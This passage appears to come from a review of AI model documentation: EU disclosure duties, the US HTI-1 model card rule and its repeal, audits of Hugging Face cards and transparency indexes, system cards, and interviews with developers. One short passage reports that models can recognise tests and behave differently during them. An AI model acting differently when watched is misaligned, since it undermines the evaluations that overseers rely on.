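The code partly makes up for the form's gaps by letting developers request more information. Each signatory publishes contact details for developers, who can ask for what they need to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their own product and to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. Companies that "intend to integrate" a model have this right, so the discharge-summary company could reasonably write to the makers of all its candidate models before choosing one.

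The company should ask the maker narrow questions, because a broad one such as "How good is the model at medicine?" invites a marketing reply. It could ask whether the maker has tested the model on summarising English clinical notes in Spanish and, if so, how many notes it used, what instructions it gave the model and how it counted omissions. It could also ask what share of the training text was Spanish. The maker might refuse to answer that on the grounds that it is a trade secret, since the code lets signatories protect confidential business information. The maker would find it harder to justify keeping a test's conditions secret if it had advertised the score.

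The code commits signatories to provide information but not to run new tests, so even a cooperative maker can pass on only what it already knows. The answer "We have not tested this" would still be useful, because a document that omits Spanish summaries leaves developers unsure whether the maker tested them.

If a maker ignores the request, the outcome depends on enforcement. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them, including by fines, from a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On that timetable, a developer in late 2026 can lodge a reasoned complaint under Article 89 and the Commission can act on it, at least for newer models. Much also depends on how strictly the Commission reads "good understanding". Developers will receive little about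 performance if it accepts a completed form as sufficient, but a refusal to describe known weaknesses would be hard to defend if it holds makers to the purpose stated in Article 53.

### The 31 source attributes in US health software

The US rule came much closer to requiring the information a buyer wants. It belonged to a certification programme for health software that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) in the Department of Health and Human Services launched in 2010. The programme is voluntary, but few vendors can ignore it. According to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

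ONC issued its HTI-1 rule in January 2024, replacing an older standard for software that advises clinicians. ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024) states that only the new standard applied after 31 December 2024. The new standard covered "predictive decision support interventions". *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which describes tools that support decisions by learning relationships from training data and then producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Examples include a score for how likely a patient is to return to hospital and an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

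For each such tool, the vendor had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users in plain language. ONC also called these attributes a model card. The vendor could show them on the screen or put them behind a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. The attributes fall into seven groups, based on the kind of information they give a buyer.

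| Subject | What the vendor had to disclose | What a hospital could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who built the tool and who paid for it | Look for conflicts of interest |
| Purpose | The output, the intended use, the intended patients and users | Check that its own patients and staff match |
| Limits | Uses outside the tool's scope; known risks | Exclude a department or a group of patients |
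| Data | The training data and the inputs, including any demographic ones | Compare the data with its own patients |
| Validation | How the vendor checked the tool, including on outside data | Judge how closely the test resembles its own wards |
| Performance | Measures of how well the tool works | Compare tools and set a baseline |
| Upkeep | Plans for monitoring and updating the tool | Write those plans into the contract |

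The EU form does not give developers comparable information on limits, validation or performance. ONC had the easier task because a sepsis alert, unlike a foundation model, has a single purpose, and its vendor can report how often it is right. HTI-1 also let vendors mark several fields, including those on external validation, as unavailable. A hospital could then at least see that nobody had tested the tool on patients from elsewhere. Readers of Data Cards wanted makers to acknowledge known gaps of this kind.

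In its objection to the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for intensive care management. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because they had less access to care, so less was spent on them. A hospital could have learned from an accurate entry for the tool's output that the score was a forecast of spending, but someone on its staff would still have had to see why that mattered.

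HTI-1 had two large gaps in coverage. Vendors had to provide the attributes only for tools they supplied with their certified software. If a hospital bought a tool elsewhere, the record vendor had no duty to document it, even when the tool's results appeared inside the vendor's own product, according to *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations*. It was also unclear whether the rule covered language models. Mondaq's legal summary, *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI*, concluded that they would probably count if a certified vendor supplied them and clinicians used them to support decisions. A discharge summary rewritten for a patient may not support a decision in that sense. If the discharge-summary company sold directly to hospitals, it would not have had to provide the attributes.

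Suppose instead that a record vendor bundled the company's product with its certified software, and that the product did fall under the rule. The vendor would have had to describe the training data, so it would have asked the company, which would have asked the maker of the underlying model. On the EU form, the maker does not tell developers the language or domain of that data. A disclosure duty at the end of a supply chain works only if someone further up has to pass the facts along, and neither set of rules ensured this for tools built on foundation models.

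### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the model card as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision, and the revisions include the model card requirements. The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, called it significantly scaled back, but it still drops the model card.

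Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors no longer have to display the source attributes or keep them up to date. The rule also removes a related requirement to manage the risks of their predictive tools, which had included monitoring for declines in performance over time. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office.

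The headline saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, including the 14 deleted criteria, many of which have nothing to do with AI. It is the present value of an annual saving that Pennic puts at $108.1 million from 2027 onward, without end, discounted at 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion. Neither total separates out the saving from dropping model cards, which is the figure needed to judge whether they were worth their cost.

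Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary on the final rule, reports three reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients; the cost of compliance discouraged investment; and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

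The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health records, welcomed the rule in general terms and was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement did not mention model cards. The proposal had cited a complaint from certified vendors that technology companies selling similar AI tools outside the programme did not have to provide them. The complaint was fair, since a hospital comparing a record vendor's sepsis alert with a start-up's might have had a model card for the first and only a brochure for the second. Removing the duty treats the two vendors equally, but it could leave the hospital without a model card for either product.

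Oversight by other bodies is the weakest of the three reasons. Many of the tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out, so only the discrimination rule covers them. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs. The model card had a place for that information, and the California Department of Justice argued that hospitals would find the rule much harder to follow without the card.

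### Who was supposed to read the cards

The dispute about whether anyone reads the attributes matters more for other kinds of documentation, because every template depends on someone reading it. In the proposed rule, ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. It also said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.

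This was weak evidence of disuse, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC published the proposal. Vendors and hospitals hold the logs that would show who opened a card, and they have little reason to publish them. The claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards is stronger and quite believable, since a nurse who has just received a sepsis alert needs to look at the patient. But a committee deciding whether to buy the alert is in a very different position. According to Nonalgorithmic, some public comments argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. A large majority of the comments on the cards opposed removing them.

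The number of people who read a model card can badly understate its value. If a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a six-person committee that approves AI tools, and only the committee reads the cards, then 0.3% of those people have read one, yet the cards have informed every purchase. Similarly, thousands of people may use a product built on a foundation model, while perhaps three people at the company that made the product read the model's card before choosing it.

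*Appendix C* of an online guide to AI governance at academic medical centres lists the source attributes as a required item when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. It warns that a vendor's failure to supply them shifts risk to the hospital. It also reports that several large centres adopted the model card format for tools they had built themselves, because the rule put them in the position of a developer. This is evidence that the fields shaped procedure at some well-resourced institutions, but it doesn't show how often committees rejected a tool because of what its card contained.

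In August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into how hospitals dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they bought. Many hospitals told investigators that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and said that vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that reduced bias. In its February 2026 letter, the California Department of Justice used these findings to rebut the claim that nobody wanted the information.

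The findings show a need, but they cannot show that the cards met that need, because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies that promotes its own model card. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important, but few people would call it unimportant in a survey, and the respondents included technology firms and consultants as well as hospitals. The use of the coalition's card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, is more persuasive, because using it took those systems some work.

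In his letter, Bonta concedes that some providers may have trouble using the cards and argues for revising them. He also gives a good reason to care about the cards' accuracy as well as their format. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a health AI company that had made false claims to hospitals about its products. A vendor willing to mislead customers in a sales pitch could also mislead them on a card, and a hospital that trusted the card because it was legally required might check less carefully. But the vendor would have put a specific false statement in writing, which is easier to challenge than a salesperson's promise.

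### Whether required fields lead to better choices

ONC's stronger objection was that it had found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how health organisations evaluated and used AI. California answered that the lack of such research did not justify giving up on transparency when so many providers wanted it. That may be right as policy, but California's letter cited no study showing such an improvement. The argument over HTI-5 produced evidence about whether providers wanted the information, but not about whether it helped them make better decisions.

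A useful study would have tested whether the attributes helped hospitals choose better tools. Researchers could have given purchasing committees descriptions of the same tools with and without the attributes, and checked how often each committee picked the tool that later worked better at its hospital. They could also have compared the performance figures on the cards with the results hospitals got. If the two differed widely, the figures would be a poor guide even for a committee that read them closely. Such a comparison might also have shown which of the 31 fields were worth keeping. A result from outside validation is probably much more useful to a hospital than the name of the tool's funder.

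Records of a tool in use can reveal things that no vendor's card would. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a trial in which Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the share to 84%. They therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. This became public only because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them. The discharge-summary company can keep the same kind of record by having clinicians check a sample of summaries and counting the medication changes they have to restore.

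Once HTI-5 takes effect, hospitals that want the attributes will have to ask for them in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them at purchase and again with each model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic that buys a standard package has little leverage. The federal rule had given every buyer the same card. Comparing hospitals that insist with those that don't may eventually show whether the fields help, although the hospitals that insist probably already choose their software carefully.

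## Audits of published documentation

Researchers have audited published documents to find out what information developers include. Their simplest measure is the fill rate, the share of documents with a given field completed.

### Model cards and dataset cards on Hugging Face

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted the model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. On 1 October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card. Those models received 90.5% of all downloads, so a developer interested in a popular model would usually have found a card for it.

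The cards were short, at 191 words on average, and most lacked the sections that a buyer needs.

| Section of the model card | Fill rate, all 32,111 cards | Fill rate, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues used software that searched for keywords, so it counted a vague section the same as a detailed one. It also counted sections that no person had written. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically.

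Even the evaluation sections often lacked results. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in each section by topic and found that 37.8% of evaluation sections described the test data, but only 26.9% gave results such as accuracy scores. Since 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section, about 4% of all cards gave results there. The true share may be higher, because sorting sentences could miss scores in tables. The results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which would hide a gap like the one between Spanish and Somali translations. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses covered unsuitable uses.

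The most downloaded models had longer and more complete cards. This may be because good documentation attracts users, which Liang and colleagues tested in a small experiment, or because the makers of popular models have more time to write it.

The contrast was sharper among datasets. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023, of which 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. Among the 7,433 cards with any text, all five recommended sections were complete for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of the datasets with no downloads.

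A dataset card can include every section and still leave out a lot. In the top 100 dataset cards, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for the general description and 33.6% for the structure of the data. A developer could learn how the files were organised but very little about whom the data left out. Hugging Face's dataset form has a place for languages, which the original model card lacks, but a developer can check it only if the model's maker names the model's datasets.

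### The AI Transparency Atlas

The Hugging Face counts are now about four years old, and few of the 6,392 accounts that had posted model cards can have belonged to large companies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covers newer documents: 100 Hugging Face cards for a range of model types and sizes, and the documentation for five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5).

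They found 947 different section names. When they grouped similar names, usage information appeared under 97, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A developer comparing the intended uses of ten models therefore can't search for one heading, and a simple program to extract the answers would miss many of them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed a card with a fixed structure that software can read, to address the same difficulty.

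More than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards covered evaluation metrics, compared with 15.4% of cards that had an evaluation section in 2022. Documentation may have improved, but the choice of cards probably explains much of the difference, since Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those for models that hardly anyone used. About 40% of the newer cards still lacked information on unsuitable uses.

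Mamirov and colleagues also devised a score out of 100. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks, are worth 20. Model details and model data get 15 points each, and intended use gets 10. The last 15 points cover inputs and outputs, hardware and software, and risk mitigation. The scoring table has 36 items across these eight sections, although the number given in the paper's text is 23.

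Scoring software searches the web for documents relevant to each item and passes what it finds to three language models. Each labels the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label determines the item's score. Scoring 50 AI models this way cost less than $3. Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic score about 80%, while most makers score below 60%.

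These totals would be of little use to the company that wants plain summaries of discharge notes. Information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is worth 5 points, information about hallucinations (content that a model invents) is worth 4, and tests of fairness and bias are worth 3. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that every high-impact model's documentation name its main benchmarks, but their scoring table has no item for benchmark results or languages. A maker could therefore score 100 without publishing any results on summarising text.

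The 50 models lost 124 of a possible 200 points (4 per model) on the hallucinations item, or 62%. The company cannot accept invented medication changes, and it would often find little or nothing in the documents about how frequently a model invents things.

Mamirov and colleagues report no check against human scorers, so the reliability of the labels is hard to judge. A majority vote reduces random errors, but three language models may share a weakness and agree on a wrong label. If the search step misses a document, all three will mark as absent something the maker disclosed. They also do not say what happens when the models choose three different labels.

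*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on this kind of automation. An AI agent and human researchers searched for the same information about six companies. Of 100 items per company, the agent missed something the humans had found on an average of 8, but found more than they did on 13. It did worst on items about training data and computing, where the answer tends to be deep inside a few long documents. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to filter out. The agent ran on Claude 4, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. A developer should still open the document before accepting that a fact is missing, particularly one about training data.

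### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards companies up to 100 points, one for each piece of information they disclose. Google scored zero for disclosure of user data. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies and one leading model from each, including Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

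The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

The drop of 17 points overstates how much the average fell among companies scored in both years. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores average 21.5. The other nine companies were also in the 2024 edition, and they averaged about 49 in 2025. Based on the changes that Wan and colleagues report for each of the nine, their average fell by only five or six points, about a third of the overall drop. Some of the nine changed much more, with Mistral losing 37 points, Meta losing 29 and IBM gaining 31.

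The items also changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point with a broad description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have, so a company that published the same facts in both years could lose points.

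Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The seven companies that did so in 2025 scored 54 on average, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because companies that write reports disclose facts that outsiders could not have found, but they note that companies unwilling to write a report may also be less open in general. A company's Index report may contain facts missing from its model card, so both are worth checking.

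The table lists the items that matter most to a downstream developer. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which makers improve specific abilities and shape how a model responds.

| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | What the discharge-summary company could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each language in the training text | 1 or 2 | None of them | How much Spanish the model has read |
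| Share of each subject area in the training data | 1 or 2 | None of them | How much of it is medical |
| Results of capability tests, published at release | 12 | All three | Whether any test resembles its own task |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 | None of them | Whether it can rerun a test on its own notes |
| Train-test overlap | 0 | None of them | Whether a high medical score may come from memory |
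| Abilities targeted in post-training | 7 | None of them | Whether the maker worked on summarising |

IBM is the only company that discloses both the languages and the subject areas of its training data. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, may disclose one of the two. It earned two of the five points for training data properties, one for the data's size and one that the published breakdown does not identify.

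Large companies' documentation in 2025 was thus almost the opposite of the model cards posted on Hugging Face in 2022, which usually described training but rarely gave test results. Of the 13 large companies, all but Midjourney published some capability tests, but eight scored zero on the properties of their training data. Commercial incentives probably explain much of this. Test results help sell a model, as Wan and colleagues point out, while details of training data could help competitors or people suing over copyright.

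Developers could put too much trust in published test results when the documentation omits the prompts and figures on train-test overlap. They need the prompts to tell whether a score came from a plain request or from long, carefully tuned instructions, and the overlap figures to tell how much of the score to discount. These omissions affect every benchmark in a document.

Information on versions is better. Every company publishes a log of changes to its model, which would help the discharge-summary company work out why its summaries had suddenly changed. But at least six companies, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no policy for numbering and retiring versions. A company building on one of those models could struggle to confirm that it is still using the version it tested.

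The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68 points, more than twice the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers may demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. However, four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Publishing a model's weights is an even less reliable sign of openness about everything else, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published weights and average about 30.

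Wan and colleagues expect the training data summaries that the EU requires to raise scores from the 2026 edition onward. Scores for disclosing languages may improve only a little if other makers follow OpenAI, whose summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't state how much of the training data is in Spanish.

### The length and content of recent system cards

The leading laboratories' documents have information missing, and they have also become much longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had imagined. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 recent model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's are the longest. At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 32 hours.

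The extra length does not make the models easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some documents consist mostly of capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. Two makers may report the same benchmark but use different versions of it, select different questions or let the model reason for longer. If one model scores 82% and another 79% under different conditions, a company choosing between them cannot tell which is better. On some popular benchmarks, the leading models score so close to the maximum that small differences mean little.

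Mamirov and colleagues describe similar differences among the late-2025 documents. Google's card for Gemini 3 has detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has the most extensive safety evaluations of the five, including tests by outside organisations, biological risk assessments and checks for deception. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.5 describes the whole system in the most detail, with sections on the risks of letting the model act by itself, attempts to understand its inner workings and its possible welfare. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra also emphasises safety.

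Regulators and safety researchers need this material. The discharge-summary company can also use some of it, since a model that deceives its users is a poor choice for medical work. But the company has to search for results on ordinary tasks in a document written largely for other readers.

The company can check such a card against its four requirements most quickly by searching for words such as "Spanish", "clinical" and "summary", then reading the conditions of each test it finds. A score in Spanish may come from multiple-choice questions, which require no writing. A medical score may come from conversations, as OpenAI's HealthBench results do, in which case it doesn't measure how often a summary omits a medicine. The company should also record the model version and the document's date, in case the maker later corrects the document.

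A card can help more with some requirements than with others. A benchmark for plain writing might transfer reasonably well to discharge summaries. Coverage of every medication change is much more specific, and a maker would have to run almost the same test to provide useful evidence. For Spanish, the company would need information about both the training text and the test results, but in the 2025 Index none of the three laboratories disclosed the mix of languages. Finally, the model must work on notes as clinicians write them, including notes from the company's own hospitals, which the maker has probably never seen.

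Campsie and colleagues also note that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic has reported this in its own testing and warned that it can reduce confidence in the results. The effect probably matters more for tests of dangerous behaviour than for tests of summarising, where a model has no obvious reason to do worse outside a test. It is still a reason for the company to test with real notes in their usual format.

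As a remedy, Campsie and colleagues tried fitting the most useful findings about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. Such a card could help a developer narrow down a long list of models, but it has little room for the test conditions on which the final choice depends.

xAI is a useful warning against relying on any single audit. It scored about 80% in the Atlas but 14 out of 100 in the Index. The Index covered Grok 3 and the Atlas team reviewed the later Grok 4.1, so xAI's documentation may have improved in between. The two lists also reward different things. According to Mamirov and colleagues, the Grok 4.1 card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which carry a lot of weight in their score. Campsie and colleagues, however, describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation, which is difficult to reconcile with a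 score of 80% for its predecessors.

### A card for a model with one purpose

In November 2026, OpenAI published a card for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material, including material that nobody has identified before. The card has separate sections on performance by demographic group, tests on real uploads, trials by outside partners, intended uses and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026).

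The classifier is free, but only approved organisations can use it. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). OpenAI therefore knows roughly who will use the model and what they will do with its output, which the maker of a foundation model can't know.

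In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card as a rare disclosure in a field that relies on a handful of opaque classifiers. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell led the original model card proposal. They single out the card's detail on precision (the share of flagged images that are abusive) and recall (the share of abusive images that are flagged). A user who lowers the threshold for flagging will catch more abuse but give human reviewers more innocent images to check. With figures for both measures, the user can choose a threshold that gives its reviewers a manageable workload.

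OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that people had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). For every 1,000 images the old tool flagged, reviewers would now check 520, and each would be nearly twice as likely to show abuse. An organisation using a similar tool could use this to estimate how many reviewers it might need, as long as its uploads resemble OpenAI's.

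The card's most troubling finding is that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A user who knows about the gap can lower the threshold, run a second detection tool or have people review more of the borderline images.

Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other makers publish no model cards, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether a rival classifier would treat children more equally. Publishing has exposed OpenAI to criticism that its competitors avoid, which may discourage other makers from publishing. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the racial tags are estimates and the test images may not match what a platform receives.

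Newsroom America reported that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and that another partner, invideo AI, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures don't show whether the classifier worked better at fal, because the 72% covers only high-confidence flags and confirming that an image is abusive is a different outcome from banning a user.

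Precision also depends on how common abuse is among the images. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent ones. On a platform where 1,000 of a million uploads are abusive, it will flag 850 abusive images and about 1,000 innocent ones, for a precision of 46%. If only 100 of the million are abusive, it will flag 85 abusive images and still about 1,000 innocent ones, and precision drops to 8%. The discharge-summary company will have the same problem if it uses software to pick out doubtful summaries for clinicians to check. The less often the model omits a medication change, the larger the share of those checks that will be false alarms.

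## Interviews with the people who write and use documentation

An audit can show that a card has no figures on invented content, but not whether the writer lacked the figures, lacked the time or chose not to publish them. Researchers have interviewed writers about such omissions and product teams about how they choose and test models. Writers often doubt that anyone reads the sections on risk, while product teams don't expect published scores to help much and rely mainly on their own tests.

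### Developers who publish their own models

In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the US and EU who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. The interviews lasted 30 to 65 minutes and covered how the developers chose benchmarks, what they disclosed and how they divided the work. Nine developers also let the researchers analyse their published documents. Two of the 17 had built foundation models and the rest had adapted existing ones, mostly by fine-tuning, so the findings apply better to the many small publishers on Hugging Face than to Google or OpenAI.

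The developers were unsure what to include, how to measure it and who should document it. Several doubted that readers wanted the sections on ethics and risk. One had written about ethical considerations at length and never received feedback on the part about bias and limitations. Another said users skipped his documentation and asked him on Discord what the model did.

Developers also tended to report whatever was easy to measure. One used FairFace, a benchmark for gender, race and age bias, to test a model that handles images and text, because the benchmark was simple to run and other makers used it. He did not report hallucinations, because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for them. If every maker reasons this way, none will be the first to report hallucinations, which may be one reason the AI Transparency Atlas found so little about them.

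Tang and colleagues describe all this as uncertainty, but some of the omissions look more like decisions. A developer at a start-up thought it was technically possible to measure hallucinations or bias, but said the company was putting efficiency first. Another asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Some who had trained on copyrighted material gave the size of a dataset but withheld details that might reveal a legal violation. Better benchmarks would help developers who don't know how to measure a weakness but wouldn't persuade those who prefer not to publish it, and a buyer can't tell from the card which kind of developer wrote it.

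The second uncertainty was how to measure a model's abilities and risks. A developer who fine-tunes models for storytelling knew what his model was for but could not find a good benchmark for it. He compared the stories that successive versions generated from the same prompt, and left standard scores off the card because maths tests don't measure storytelling. A foundation model developer complained that rivals reported only the scores from the looser of two scoring rules for IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

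Measuring risks also takes skills that many teams lack. One academic team looked for problems by chatting with its model but could not establish what kinds of hallucination occurred or how often, so its documentation could offer only a general warning. In another team, the company's ethics specialists ran the tests and helped write the section on bias and risks, the only section the developers had not written themselves. In the most detailed card that Tang and colleagues reproduce, the model's makers describe giving it photographs of people and asking it to write a CV, a dating profile or an account of an arrest for each. They also disclose that the model will offer a medical diagnosis if asked, which a health company could address by adding a filter or choosing another model.

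The developers were also unsure who should document a model that several parties had worked on in turn. One knew his model might treat men and women differently but did not report it, because the training dataset was public and he assumed other people were testing for such differences. Another team pasted the same disclaimer into every card. A third developer tested models extensively on the tasks paying customers cared about, but for open releases relied on standard benchmarks and told users to check the model on their own task.

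That last division of labour makes sense for tests that only the user can run, such as those on the discharge-summary company's own notes, but less sense for training data, which users cannot inspect. Tang and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms assign roles, so that the foundation model's maker documents the training data, the fine-tuner reports tests in its own field, and the company running the product keeps the list of suitable uses up to date. This last role may be the hardest to fill, because a company gains little by publishing lessons its competitors can use.

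### What earlier studies found inside companies

According to Tang and colleagues, earlier research found that writers inside companies generally knew what to document but lacked clear guidelines, time and management support. The evidence for the lack of time and support is strong. In 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had worked with (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 2022). "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one said. Of the 11 datasheets the researchers analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers.

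Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners at AI companies, large technology firms and consultancies. A start-up founder called documentation a luxury. Engineers said that it did not count towards promotion, and that when a model's owner left, the company often lost what that person knew about the model.

There is less support for the claim that writers knew what to record. In the study by Heger and colleagues, five participants answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. Others were unsure how much detail to give, who would read the documentation, or whether it was their job to track down missing answers. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Chang and Custis found that writers struggled to foresee how others might use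 or misuse a model, and to give enough detail to be useful but not so much that people wouldn't read it.

Generative models seem to have made these difficulties worse. One developer told Tang and colleagues that he had found it easy to define the proper use of an earlier model he built, which detected empathy in text, but could not do the same for a language model.

Some of the practitioners Chang and Custis interviewed worked at companies where a product could not launch until its documentation had passed review. Open platforms mostly lack this remedy, because someone who fine-tunes a model on Hugging Face can't impose such a rule on the model's original maker the way a manager can impose it on colleagues.

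### How product teams choose and test models

The closest study of downstream developers is *Results-Actionability Gap*, by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026). Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built products on models they accessed through an API. The products included a system that writes up clinical conversations, a legal research tool and a creative writing assistant. The practitioners' employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies.

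Seven of the 19 described using benchmarks or leaderboards (public rankings of models by score), mostly to pick models to try. One used Hugging Face's rankings to narrow a search. None ran a broad benchmark suite to evaluate a finished product, and one of the seven called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

To judge the product, the teams relied mainly on people:

| Method | Practitioners who described it, out of 19 | Example |
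|---|---|---|
| Feedback from users | 17 | Thumbs up or down; watching people think aloud |
| Review by experts | 15 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | A second model checking answers against source documents |
| Informal trials, or "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying prompts to see whether the output feels right |

Informal trials can be quite orderly. The designer of the writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for many characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded marks in a large spreadsheet. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such judgement is necessary because models' output varies and often has no single right answer. Their argument is persuasive for a character's voice but less so for medication, because a summary either includes or omits a change of dose, and the discharge-summary company can count the omissions.

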